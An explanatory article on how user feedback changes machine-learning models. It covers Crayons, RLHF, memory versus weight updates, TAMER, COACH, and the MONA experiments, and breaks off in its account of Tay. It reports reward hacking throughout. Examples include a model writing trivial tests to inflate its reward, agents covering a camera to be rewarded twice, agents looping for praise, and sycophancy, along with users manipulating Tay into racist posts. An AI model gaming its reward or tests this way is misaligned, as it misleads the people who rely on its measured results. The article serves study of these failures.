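# How user feedback and interaction data change a machine learning model over time

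## What interactive learning is, and where feedback can be stored

Interactive machine learning trains a model in short, repeated cycles in which a person sees the model's behaviour and reacts, and the reaction changes the model. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. In most projects, specialists do the training, and the people who later use the product have little say in it. Interactive methods give these users more say. A user may press a thumbs-up button, correct a mistake, or rephrase a question, and a developer can use any of these reactions to change the model.

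Early work on interactive learning concerned small models that one person could train for their own purposes. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which produce text in reply to text, with a single model serving millions of people. Depending on where the developer stores it, one user's correction may affect only the current conversation, that user's conversations for months, or the answers everyone else gets.

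### Origins and definition

The phrase "interactive machine learning" goes back at least to 2000, when Ware, Frank and colleagues used it in the title of a paper about letting users build classifiers, models that sort things into categories. Fails and Olsen's *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003) proposed the cycle that later researchers took up: the user trains a classifier, views its output and corrects it.

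In *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction*, Fails and Olsen describe Crayons, a tool they built around this cycle. A designer who wants a camera to follow a hand paints a few pixels of a photograph as skin and a few as background. Crayons trains a classifier on those pixels and overlays its prediction for every pixel on the photograph. In their example, the first classifier labelled too much of the hand as background. The designer painted more skin, and the second classifier recognized most of the hand but also labelled some of the background as skin. Another round of painting corrected this.

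For a designer to correct the classifier interactively, it had to train in one to three seconds on roughly 100,000 painted pixels, each with about 175 measured features. The neural networks of the day were too slow, so Fails and Olsen used decision trees, which sort examples through a series of simple tests. Classical machine learning tries to make accurate predictions on new data from a limited training set. Fails and Olsen cared less about this because training was fast enough for a designer to correct a wrong prediction at once by painting over it.

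In *Interactive Machine Learning*, a talk on the same work, Olsen points out that a user in a tight feedback loop changes the distribution of the training data as a side effect. Crayons users painted mostly where the classifier failed, so their examples were far from representative. This was acceptable because they could see how each correction affected the whole image. A chatbot user sees only one reply and can't see how the same correction would affect answers to other people's questions.

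*Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) defines interactive machine learning more generally, as learning in which updates are rapid (the model changes immediately after the user's input), focused (only one aspect of it changes) and incremental (no single update changes it drastically). Its counterexample is a project in which specialists grouped protein structures and then met with biochemists, who objected that two proteins did not belong together or that a group was too small. The specialists then adjusted the grouping before the next meeting. Recommender systems are the most familiar interactive example, because a "like" promptly affects the next suggestions.

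The model also influences its users. Amershi and colleagues describe a professional cellist who trained a system to recognise her bowing gestures and learned from its errors that her bowing was less precise than she had thought. A developer who studies only the model therefore misses changes in its users.

Active learning is a related technique in which the algorithm picks the examples for a person to label, often those it is least certain about. According to the review *Human-in-the-loop machine learning*, the system keeps control in active learning, while the user and system work more closely together in interactive learning. Active learning can reach a given accuracy with fewer labels, but people tire of it. When Cakmak and colleagues had people teach a robot this way, participants found the constant questions annoying, and some said they would "turn their brain off".

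Ordinary training on human preferences differs from interactive learning in who reacts and when. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers typically pay raters to compare answers, then use the comparisons to adjust the model. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the online AI magazine Transformer, describes this work as happening in big chunks before release. Paid raters follow written guidelines to judge answers to other people's questions, whereas a user reacts to one answer to their own question, or doesn't react at all. The mathematics of the update may be identical in both cases, which is one reason people confuse them.

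### The feedback loop, step by step

The loop begins when the model acts. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains a model by scoring what it tries, treats the model as a policy, a rule that gives each possible response a probability in each situation. The probability of response y in situation x is written π(y | x). For a chatbot, x is all the text the model reads before it answers, called the context. It includes the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and the latest message. The chatbot samples its response from these probabilities, so the same question can get a long answer one time and a short one the next.

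The user then reacts, giving explicit or implicit feedback. Explicit feedback is a deliberate rating, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Implicit feedback is a signal that developers infer from what users do or say next, such as when a programmer keeps a suggested edit or a reader repeats a request. People give much more than ratings when they can respond however they like. In a study that Amershi and colleagues describe, Stumpf and colleagues showed people paper mock-ups of an email classifier's explanations and let them correct the classifier freely. They collected about 500 pieces of feedback of many different kinds.

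The product logs the user's reaction. A useful record also includes the context, the response, and the version of the model that responded. Developers need the version because they often want on-policy data, which comes from interactions with the same version of the model they are training. Logs from an older version contain responses the current version may no longer give, and they lack reactions to any mistakes the model has started making since.

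In the next step, extraction, someone has to turn a click or a sentence into a reward, the score that reinforcement learning trains a policy to increase. A thumbs-up might count as +1 and a thumbs-down as −1, but a repeated request has no obvious value. Even deliberate ratings can mislead. In an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal, also described by Amershi and colleagues, people trained a simulated agent to bake a cake by rewarding or punishing what it had just done. Participants also gave positive feedback to objects they wanted the agent to use next, such as an empty bowl. Treating that feedback as a reward for past actions would have reinforced the wrong behavior. The agent's learning improved significantly when the researchers changed the system to treat the feedback as guidance.

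In the same step, developers may filter out private information, spam and duplicates. They also have to look for feedback poisoning, where someone gives feedback intended to plant false or harmful behaviour in a model that learns from it.

If the feedback is then used to update the policy, training adjusts the policy's weights to raise the average reward, E[r(x, y)], over the situations in the data. Suppose a policy answers a question in one sentence with probability 0.2 and at length with probability 0.8, and users score the short answer +1 and the long one −1. The average reward is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Increasing the short answer's probability to 0.3 raises the average to −0.4, and training continues in that direction as long as the average keeps rising.

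These calculations include no check on whether the score still measures what its designers wanted. Reward hacking means raising the reward in a way they did not intend. With human ratings, the best-known example is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user more than the facts or the user's interests support.

Last, the developer tests the new version and releases or discards it. Each version tested is a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights saved during training. Tests have to cover old skills as well as the behaviour users complained about, because training a model on new material can make it lose earlier skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The full loop takes a few seconds in Crayons. For a large chatbot it usually takes weeks or months, though the coding company Cursor, which retrains a model on its users' reactions, has cut this to hours.

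### Four places to keep a correction

An update can leave the weights unchanged. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues use an internal state z to describe any system that adapts after release. This state may include the conversation, saved notes and the weights. Given a question x, the system draws its output from p(· | z, x), so the same question can get a different answer once z has changed. In a fully frozen system, z never changes. They sort systems by which part of z changes: the context, an external store, or the parameters (a broader term that covers the weights). It is useful to further divide parameter changes into changes to an adapter, which is a small set of added weights trained on top of a fixed model, and changes to the shared weights that serve everyone.

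| Place | How long it lasts | Whom it affects | Can a person read it? | How to undo it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current context | Until the conversation ends, often fading sooner | One conversation | Yes, it is plain text | Retract it or start a new conversation | Space in the context |
| Saved memory | Until someone deletes or revises the entry | Usually one user | Yes, if the product displays it | Delete the entry from the store | Storage, retrieval, and space in each later context |
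| Adapter | Until the operator removes or retrains it | Whoever the operator loads it for | No, only its effects show | Unload it, along with everything else it holds | Training data, a training run, extra work in serving |
| Shared weights | Until later training overwrites it | Every user of that version | No, only its effects show | Return to an earlier checkpoint, or train again | A training run, broad testing and a release |

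When a user types "answer in one sentence", the instruction becomes part of the model's context and works immediately, without training. It changes the probabilities of the model's responses but leaves the weights unchanged. This is one-off prompting, and its effect ends with the conversation.

The effect of a correction often fades before the conversation ends. In Smith's *Interview with Minji Park* (2026), Park, a doctoral candidate at the Korea Institute of Energy Technology, says that a chatbot asked to "talk simple" would apologise and explain plainly, but its sentences would be too complicated again a few turns later. Many users will recognise this, though it is only one person's report.

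Persistent adaptation is a change in behaviour that outlasts the conversation that caused it. The easiest way to achieve it is memory, which is text saved from past interactions and added to the context of later ones. For example, the product writes a note such as "prefers one-sentence answers" and inserts it the next time the user opens a chat. *Hypomnemata and the New Industrialization of Memory in GenAI* (Dobson, 2026) dates this feature in commercial chatbots to early 2025 and stresses that it makes them appear to keep adapting while the language model remains unchanged. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026), written for a law firm's clients, similarly explains that an assistant that remembers a user is reading selected notes.

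In March 2026, Google launched a tool that moves a person's memories from other assistants into Gemini. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) observes that Google's demonstration transfers these memories as a block of pasted text. The transfer involves no model weights. Gaertner objects to the content of such text, which a system assembles from asides over months of chats and which records the system's interpretation of what the user meant. The user who asked for one-sentence answers may have been in a hurry that day, but a memory entry can turn that passing wish into a standing preference. The user will find out only by reading the entry or by wondering why a question about a medical result got a twelve-word answer.

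Undoing a memory requires changing the store, not just the current context. Park and colleagues tested this on 44 items from a public benchmark in which a user states a fact and later replaces it. They either deleted the outdated line from the prompt or retracted it in the saved state that the assistant reads. On that turn, the two methods gave the same accuracy, between 0.659 and 0.705 depending on the model. On the next turn, the deleted line came back in 31 of the 44 items, while the retracted line never did. The result for retraction almost follows from the design, since the assistant rebuilds its context from the saved state. The result for deletion is more useful because it suggests that telling a chatbot to ignore something doesn't remove it. Park notes that the test involved no live users.

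An adapter stores the preference as numbers. The common method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). The original model multiplies by a large matrix of weights, W. LoRA keeps W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model multiplies by W + BA instead. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so there are 65,536 numbers to train, 1/256 as many as in W. *Teaching AI to learn* compares the size of a whole adapter to that of a short iPhone video, and says the method suits small changes but cannot store large new skills.

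A single message from the user who wants one-sentence answers is too little to train on. The developer would need a set of examples, perhaps past questions paired with short answers that the user accepted. The adapter would then produce short answers without any reminder in the context, and unloading it would restore the old behaviour exactly. But nobody can read the adapter and find the part that controls answer length. If it has also learned the user's preference for British spelling, removing one preference while keeping the other requires retraining.

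When a user's request for short answers is used to train the shared weights, it is combined with feedback from millions of other users. Suppose 30% of users like one-sentence answers and 70% like longer ones, and each gives +1 or −1 accordingly. A short answer then earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, and a long one earns +0.4. Training on this reward makes answers longer for everyone, including the user who asked for short ones. A sensible developer would instead reward short answers only where the context contains a request for one. The model then learns to be brief when asked, which helps this user without shortening answers for the others. Shared weights are best suited to general rules like this, while an individual's preferences fit better in memory or an adapter.

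Pacchiardi and colleagues note that developers can store feedback and update parameters either separately for each user or centrally for all users. For example, if a company kept one memory file for a whole team, one member's instruction to "answer in one sentence" would shorten everyone's replies, even though the model's weights had not changed.

### Why chatbots keep fixed weights between releases

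A chatbot that greets a user by name and recalls last month's project usually has the same weights it had on release day, with the facts about the user stored in a separate database. *Teaching AI to learn* explains that praise during a chat doesn't change the weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the normal sequence, in which a company collects feedback, trains a new version, evaluates it, and only then replaces the old one. Through this process, users' reactions can affect the new version's weights, in bulk and after a delay.

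Abuse is one reason for the delay. If every message changed the model, hostile users could steer it towards racism, and no one could inspect the change before it reached other users. Well-meaning users could also make the model worse, though less obviously. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant that updates itself based on what satisfies its users. Many people who object to a refusal have a legitimate purpose, so the assistant would gradually refuse less, even without an attack. This would happen because the reward measures user satisfaction without accounting for whether the refusal was right.

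Forgetting is another problem. The effects of safety training are stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so an update that erodes old skills can also weaken its refusals of harmful requests. The damage is hard to repair, because nobody knows how to reliably remove one harmful pattern from the weights, whereas an operator can delete a harmful document from a store. Safety test results also apply only to the version tested, so if the weights change daily, the results are out of date within a day.

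Private weights for each user also complicate serving, because a provider keeps costs down by running many users' requests through one copy of the weights at the same time. A single user also generates little data to train on. The essay *When Memories Get Good* makes this point in arguing that context and memory can substitute for weight updates for most practical purposes. That is surely right for a preference about sentence length, but it is less obvious for a skill that takes long practice and is hard to write down.

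The general picture still holds in late 2026. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe memory features as already widely used and changes to the weights after release as a subject of research. In November, Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that current models lack basic learning capabilities and that this makes them less productive at work. Patel gave the example of GPT-6, saying it still cannot replace a video editor.

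Researchers disagree about how hard the remaining problem is. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" on *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast page from the investment firm Sequoia Capital. He has a stake in being right, because he co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) reports on a new paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues in which a language model with 27 billion parameters adjusts its own weights. The researchers tested the model by giving it a broken version of itself to repair. This is a real advance on frozen weights, but a broken model has a known correct state to return to, and a user's irritated reply doesn't define one.

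The clearest exception in a product is Cursor. According to Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten, Cursor evaluates a new version of its model on an internal benchmark every five hours, deploys it if it has improved, and discards it if not. *我们距离RSI还有多远？* by 张 relays his description in a Chinese-language account of a podcast discussion that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. The weights still stay fixed between releases, but releases can be as little as five hours apart.

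O'Neill also said that when developers repeatedly make small updates for a single company or task, training the model to imitate examples leads to catastrophic forgetting after some hundreds of rounds. Reinforcement learning, O'Neill added, changes the weights less, so it preserves general abilities better but adds little new knowledge. The three researchers in the discussion still expect releases to become more frequent, going from one every three months to weekly, daily and eventually hourly. Outsiders may find it hard to tell how far a given chatbot has moved towards such frequent updates because, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes, companies disclose little about how often they update their models.

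## TAMER: training an agent by praise and blame

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a way to train an agent with two keys, one for praise and one for blame. An agent is a program that takes one action after another, such as placing pieces in Tetris. Each key press changes the agent's weights during the game, so the trainer soon sees the effect, as a Crayons user does after painting a few pixels. Painting gives the classifier the right answer, but a key press only rates what the agent has just done. People can therefore train an agent to do something they can't do themselves, such as fly a helicopter, as long as they can tell good flying from bad.

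TAMER is tiny by current standards, but the research around it raised two questions that apply to any model trained on ratings. One is how far ahead a model should look when maximising people's approval. The other is what people compare its behaviour with when they approve.

### From a key press to the next action

Most reinforcement learning agents get their reward from a programmer's formula, such as one point for every line cleared in Tetris. A TAMER agent has no such formula and instead builds a model of its human trainer, Ĥ(s, a), which predicts how much praise the trainer would give for action a in state s. The state describes the current situation, such as the blocks on a Tetris board.

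At each time step, the program first checks for key presses. If the trainer has pressed a key, the program compares its value with Ĥ's prediction and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the difference. Suppose Ĥ predicted 0.2 for a placement and the trainer gave it +1. The error is 0.8, and if each update corrects a tenth of the error, the prediction rises to 0.28. If the trainer has pressed nothing, the model stays the same, because the trainer may have looked away or may be satisfied with the result and have stopped giving feedback. Either way, the program then calculates Ĥ for every available action and takes the one with the highest prediction.

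Reinforcement learning agents usually need to take some random actions to discover better ones. Knox and Stone found that TAMER could often do without them, because blame also leads the agent to try other actions. Each time the trainer punishes an action, its predicted value drops, until another action ranks higher. This fails when the trainer doesn't know about the best action.

People also take time to react, and Knox and Stone assumed that nobody can respond in less than 0.2 seconds. This delay matters a good deal in Mountain Car, a standard test in which a simulated car rocks between two hills to gain enough speed to climb one of them. The car acts about every 0.15 seconds, so it takes several actions before a key press arrives. The delay hardly matters in Tetris, where the agent placed less than one piece a second.

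TAMER divides the credit for each press among recent actions, according to the probability that the trainer was reacting to each one. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone treated all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. If actions began 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60 seconds before the press, the latest gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two oldest get 37.5% each.

### Sixty-six lines by the third game

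Nine people, at least a quarter of whom could not program, trained agents to play Tetris. They received instructions but no explanation of the algorithm. Each trained an agent three times, and Knox and Stone treated the first two runs as practice. In the final run, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines by their third game. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for methods that learned from the game's score, without a human trainer.

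| Method | Lines cleared in game 3 | Lines cleared at peak | Games to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | About 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | About 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | About 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

TAMER learned far faster than the other methods but stopped improving far sooner. Most trainers quit by the end of the fifth game, saying they did not think they could make the agent any better. The comparison slightly favors TAMER because it counts the agent's games but not the trainers' two practice runs. The results also depend heavily on the trainer. In a later experiment, eight of the 27 Tetris trainers ended up with agents that could not clear ten lines a game.

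The Mountain Car results were less dramatic. Nineteen people trained agents, which Knox and Stone compared with two versions of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, Sarsa(λ). On average, the TAMER agents did better throughout than the version tuned for fast learning. They beat the version tuned for longer training only for the first five episodes, after which the two were about level. (An episode is one attempt at the task, ending when the car reaches the goal.) The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

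### How much should later praise count?

An agent that plans ahead has to decide how much a reward in the future is worth now. Reinforcement learning settles this with a discount factor, γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. The agent tries to maximise its return:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current action, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now. With γ = 1, all rewards count equally. With γ = 0, only the current reward counts, and researchers call such an agent myopic.

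TAMER uses γ = 0, so the agent ignores future rewards when choosing a move. Knox and Stone reasoned that this could work even in Tetris, where short-sighted play does badly, because the trainer has already looked ahead. A good player praises a placement because it leaves room for later pieces, so the praise already includes the placement's long-term value. When a programmed score arrives only at the end of a game, the agent must work out which of its many moves earned it. An attentive trainer removes most of that problem by rating each move shortly after it happens. The agent can then use supervised learning, which fits a model to labelled examples and is generally easier than learning from a delayed score.

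Knox and Stone (2014) point out in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that a myopic agent learns what to do in each state but not the goal behind it, so the trainer has to micromanage. A far-sighted agent could in principle learn where the goal is and find its own way there, perhaps by a better route than the trainer knew.

Other researchers had also kept their horizons short, apparently without noticing the pattern. Knox and Stone looked up the discount factors in earlier projects that trained agents on human reward, writing to the researchers where necessary. Most were between 0.7 and 0.9, whereas projects with programmed rewards rarely use values below 0.9. One project, which trained the controller of a prosthetic arm, used 0.99, but its time steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for about 13% as much as an immediate one.

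### Circling for praise

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone suggested that the pattern occurs because people praise more than they blame. They reviewed the records of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents in Tetris or Mountain Car. Forty-five had given more praise than blame, and the other had given equal amounts. The eight trainers with hopeless Tetris agents had also mostly praised them. In Thomaz and Breazeal's kitchen experiment, 16 of 18 people gave more praise than blame even in the first quarter of training, when the agent was generally at its worst.

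Mostly positive feedback causes trouble for a far-sighted agent if reaching the goal ends the episode, because the praise then ends too. Take an invented example. A robot can reach its goal in five steps, and the trainer gives +1 for each. The robot can also walk in circles, for which an encouraging trainer gives +0.2 a step on average. At γ = 0.99, the two options are worth:

- finishing: 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴ ≈ 4.9
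- circling forever: 0.2 / (1 − 0.99) = 20

An agent that maximises its return will therefore circle forever, even though the trainer praised each step towards the goal five times as much as each step of circling. With a discount factor γ, finishing returns (1 − γ⁵) / (1 − γ) and circling returns 0.2 / (1 − γ). These are equal when γ⁵ = 0.8, or γ ≈ 0.956. Below that value the robot finishes, and at γ = 0 it compares only the immediate rewards, +1 and +0.2.

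Knox and Stone call a loop of this kind a positive circuit. To see whether real feedback produced such circuits, they trained agents on the reward models from 19 Mountain Car trainers, using a range of discount factors. At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, in which the car failed to reach the goal within the 400-step limit. At γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. Every model also yielded more predicted praise per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so the agents were succeeding at maximising their reward. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents at γ = 1, and all five went round in loops.

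But these trainers had originally worked with a myopic agent and might have behaved differently with a far-sighted one. So Knox and Stone ran a second experiment in which 42 people, recruited online, each trained an agent with one of five discount factors (γ). The agent moved through a maze of 30 squares, where the shortest route to the goal took 19 steps. Training stopped once the agent had reached the goal five times, or after 300 steps. Success fell steadily as γ rose. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was significant (p = 0.0006), as was the difference between 0 and 0.9 (p = 0.03), but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not. With only seven to ten people per group, the experiment could not have detected small differences.

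The feedback fits the explanation well. Of the 42 reward models, 35 contained at least one positive circuit, including half of the models from trainers who had given more blame than praise. Within each group, every agent that never reached the goal had received a higher ratio of praise to blame than every agent that did. Some trainers worked out what was happening. One, whose agent used γ = 0.9, reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that "only" the punishment key worked.

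### Removing the finish line

A trainer could avoid positive circuits by giving only blame, since the agent would then hurry to the goal to end the blame. Few people would do this unprompted, and it can backfire. If the maze has a pit that also ends the episode and is closer than the goal, the agent will head for the pit.

Knox and Stone, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), instead tried making the task continuing, so that an agent that reached the goal went straight back to the start and kept collecting reward. In the invented example, the robot that finishes now earns +1 a step indefinitely, for a discounted total of 100 at γ = 0.99, compared with 20 for circling. Adding the same amount to every reward in a continuing task leaves the best policy unchanged, so a trainer's overall bias toward positive reward should do no harm.

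They repeated the maze experiment with this one change and about 20 people per group. The far-sighted agents now did well. Success rates were similar at every discount factor below 1, and the group at γ = 0.99 had the highest share of agents that reached the goal all five times. Performance was lower at γ = 1, which does not suit endless tasks because the sum of rewards can grow without limit.

The far-sighted agents had also learned something about the goal. Knox and Stone started the successfully trained agents from each of ten squares off the best route. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 found the goal from all ten. When the researchers blocked the best route, 9 of those 19 found another way. Only one of 14 managed this at γ = 0.9, and none did at lower values. TAMER gives up this benefit by using γ = 0.

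The remedy worked partly because the maze was small. The agent could recalculate the value of all 30 squares about 40 times per step. In a larger task it would have to concentrate on states near its current position, and when Knox and Stone imposed that restriction, success fell sharply. The average time to reach the goal for the first time rose from 93 steps to 272. They suspect the praise bias was again the cause. Squares the agent had visited had positive values because the trainer had praised it there, while unvisited squares still had their starting value of zero, so the agent tended to stay where it had been. A language model can produce vastly more situations than a 30-square maze, so the restricted agent's results are probably more relevant to it.

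### COACH: praise measured against current behaviour

TAMER treats a trainer's feedback as a fairly stable property of each action. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) argues that people instead judge an action against the agent's current behaviour. For example, a parent may applaud a toddler's first steps but wouldn't applaud a ten-year-old for walking.

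To test this, they asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. The dog's behaviour followed a script. In the first two rounds, some people saw a bad dog that walked straight across the forbidden squares, some a mediocre dog that took a detour, and some a good dog that took the best permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. People rated each step on a scale from −50 (a mild electric shock) to +50 (praise and treats).

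Everyone saw the same first step in the third round, but on average people rated it positively only if it improved on what they had seen before. Those who had previously seen the bad dog gave it an average of +9.8, compared with −18.3 from those who had seen the mediocre dog and −10.8 from those who had seen the good dog.

MacGlashan and colleagues describe this kind of feedback with the advantage function:

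A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a now and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the return it can expect if it follows that policy from state s onward. The advantage is therefore how much better or worse the action is than the agent's usual behaviour. Suppose a good action is worth 10 and a bad one 0. If the agent chooses the good action 20% of the time, V is 2 and the good action's advantage is 8. Once the agent chooses it 90% of the time, V is 9 and the advantage is 1. When the agent always chooses it, the advantage is zero, so a trainer who gives feedback this way no longer praises it.

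MacGlashan and colleagues show that the same formula explains why a trainer might first praise a middling action and later punish it. If the example included an action worth 5, that action would have an advantage of +5 while the agent nearly always chose the bad action, and −5 once it nearly always chose the good one.

Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the feedback f directly to change the policy's weights, θ:

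Δθ = α · ∇π(s, a) · f / π(s, a)

The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction of weight change that makes the action just taken more probable, and α sets the size of the change. Praise moves the weights in that direction, blame moves them the opposite way, and no feedback leaves them unchanged. Dividing by π(s, a), the action's current probability, compensates for common actions receiving feedback more often. Standard algorithms of this type use a "critic" to estimate the advantage from rewards, but in COACH the person takes the critic's place.

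TAMER and COACH can respond to the same praise in opposite ways. MacGlashan and colleagues used a burst of rewards to train a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, to stay still when it saw a pink ball. They then trained it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When shown both objects, the TAMER-trained robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once, it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the one TAMER had learned to predict for staying, so it lowered that prediction below the one for moving. Under COACH, any praise makes the praised action more likely.

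The researchers also compared the algorithms in a simulated maze, using computer-generated feedback. When feedback depended only on whether each action was right, TAMER did slightly better than COACH. When feedback equalled the advantage, COACH did best, and 29% of TAMER's runs never improved in 100 episodes. This shows how much the choice of algorithm matters if people's feedback follows the advantage function, but not whether it does. On the TurtleBot, COACH learned all five behaviours they tried, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned three. One of the researchers did all the training on the robot and deliberately used techniques that suit COACH.

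The dog experiment is better evidence about people, but it only partly fits the theory. A dog that takes the detour every time is doing what it usually does, so the detour's advantage is zero. People still punished this dog at least as much as one that had got worse. Frustration may be one reason, since these trainers had already rated the detour twice and the scripted dog had ignored them.

The praise bias also fits COACH's formula poorly. An agent's advantages average out to zero over the actions it takes, so a trainer who followed the formula would give about as much blame as praise. Almost none of Knox and Stone's trainers gave such balanced feedback. They may have been comparing the agent with how it used to behave, or they may just have been kind. If kindness adds the same bonus to every action in a given state, COACH's average update doesn't change.

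Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can behave sub-optimally with three kinds of feedback, including advantages. They proposed a variant that updates by episode and proved that it converges for all three.

The general idea has lasted better than the algorithm. The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it beyond human feedback to any signal that depends on the learner's current ability. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) applies a related idea to comparisons, in which people choose the better of two stretches of behaviour. Developers usually assume that people choose the stretch with more total reward. If people instead choose the one with fewer missed opportunities, a model trained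 on their choices learns advantages, which developers then use as though they were rewards. These advantages are measured against the best possible behaviour, whereas COACH measures them against the agent's current behaviour.

### Newer tests on robots and language models

Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, looked for the praise bias with a physical robot. Fourteen people watched recordings of the robot trying to pick up a soft toy and put it in the right place, and pressed one key for good and another for bad. Half the attempts were clear failures, but people still gave 1.71 times as much praise as blame when the robot had a plain face, and 2.65 times as much when it had a cute one with large eyes. The effect of the face was not statistically significant (p = 0.061).

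Eggers and colleagues also modified TAMER to correct for over-generous trainers by randomly turning some of their praise into blame. In a small simulated maze, this helped when two-thirds of the feedback was positive, although the agent's score stayed below zero. However, the program identifies an over-generous trainer by comparing the feedback with a programmed reward, and TAMER's main attraction is that it works without one.

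Human feedback may be noisier than TAMER or COACH allows for. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) examined real-time ratings from 50 people across three simple games. People gave very different ratings to nearly identical moments within the same stretch of play. The agent's behaviour had hardly changed between those moments, so a change in what people were comparing it with is unlikely to explain the difference. Lapses in attention or uneven reaction times seem more plausible.

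The strongest recent evidence on horizons comes from language models. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) trains an agent to maximise only the reward for the current step, as TAMER does, while an overseer supplies the foresight by rating how useful the step is likely to be later. The method is meant to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps, where an early action makes it easier to earn an undeserved reward later. This differs from circling for praise, but both problems depend on the agent counting future rewards.

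In one experiment, a model based on Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they were thorough. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for passing also reinforced whatever tests had made passing easy. The model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set of tests with the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests the researchers had held back. With MONA, the model received the same ratings, but the tests earned credit only for their own quality. It scored lower on the measured reward and higher on the held-back tests. The experiment is somewhat artificial because the researchers had told the model it was a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement.

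A simpler experiment shows that the best horizon depends on how accurate the overseer's approval is. An agent earned a reward for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected this. Agents with long horizons learned to cover the camera with one block and collect the reward twice, while agents with a horizon of one step did not. But when the researchers made the approval less accurate, agents with very short horizons could not do the task and needed somewhat longer ones. The approval in these experiments came from language models or formulas, so the results are limited evidence of how human trainers would do.

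MONA also relies on the overseer judging a plan before its results are known. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on simulated outcomes instead, the hacking returned. And a short horizon does not protect against a bad action that is rewarded immediately. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, since a flattering reply can win approval in a single step. This makes short-term approval a risky training target for chatbots.

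## Tay and BlenderBot 3: public chatbots that learned from strangers

The people who trained TAMER and COACH agents had agreed to teach, and most seem to have wanted the agent to do well. A company that opens a chatbot to the public can't choose its trainers. Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot on Twitter, in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day because users had got it to post racist abuse. Meta's BlenderBot 3, released in 2022, also collected reactions from anyone who offered them, but its developers expected hostile users and planned to sort the feedback before training on it.

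### Tay's sixteen hours

Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March 2016 as an experiment in "conversational understanding". Tay wrote in the style of a young American woman and replied to people who tweeted at it. Users of the message board 4chan soon took an interest. A writer on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) read their threads and dates the first to 11 a.m. that day. The writer describes the trolling as enthusiastic but essentially random, and saw no sign that anyone knew how Tay worked.

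Tay was soon praising Hitler and insulting feminists. Microsoft deleted many of the worst tweets and took the bot offline about 16 hours after launch. A company spokesperson, quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". Microsoft apologised on 25 March 2016 in *Learning from Tay's introduction* and said that the attackers had exploited a vulnerability. Dave Lee noted in *Tay*, a BBC report on the apology, that the company did not explain what the vulnerability was.

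Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online on 30 March while testing it. Tay posted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, filling the feeds of more than 200,000 followers (Fortune, 2016). This looks like an ordinary software fault rather than something Tay had learned from users.

### What Tay had learned

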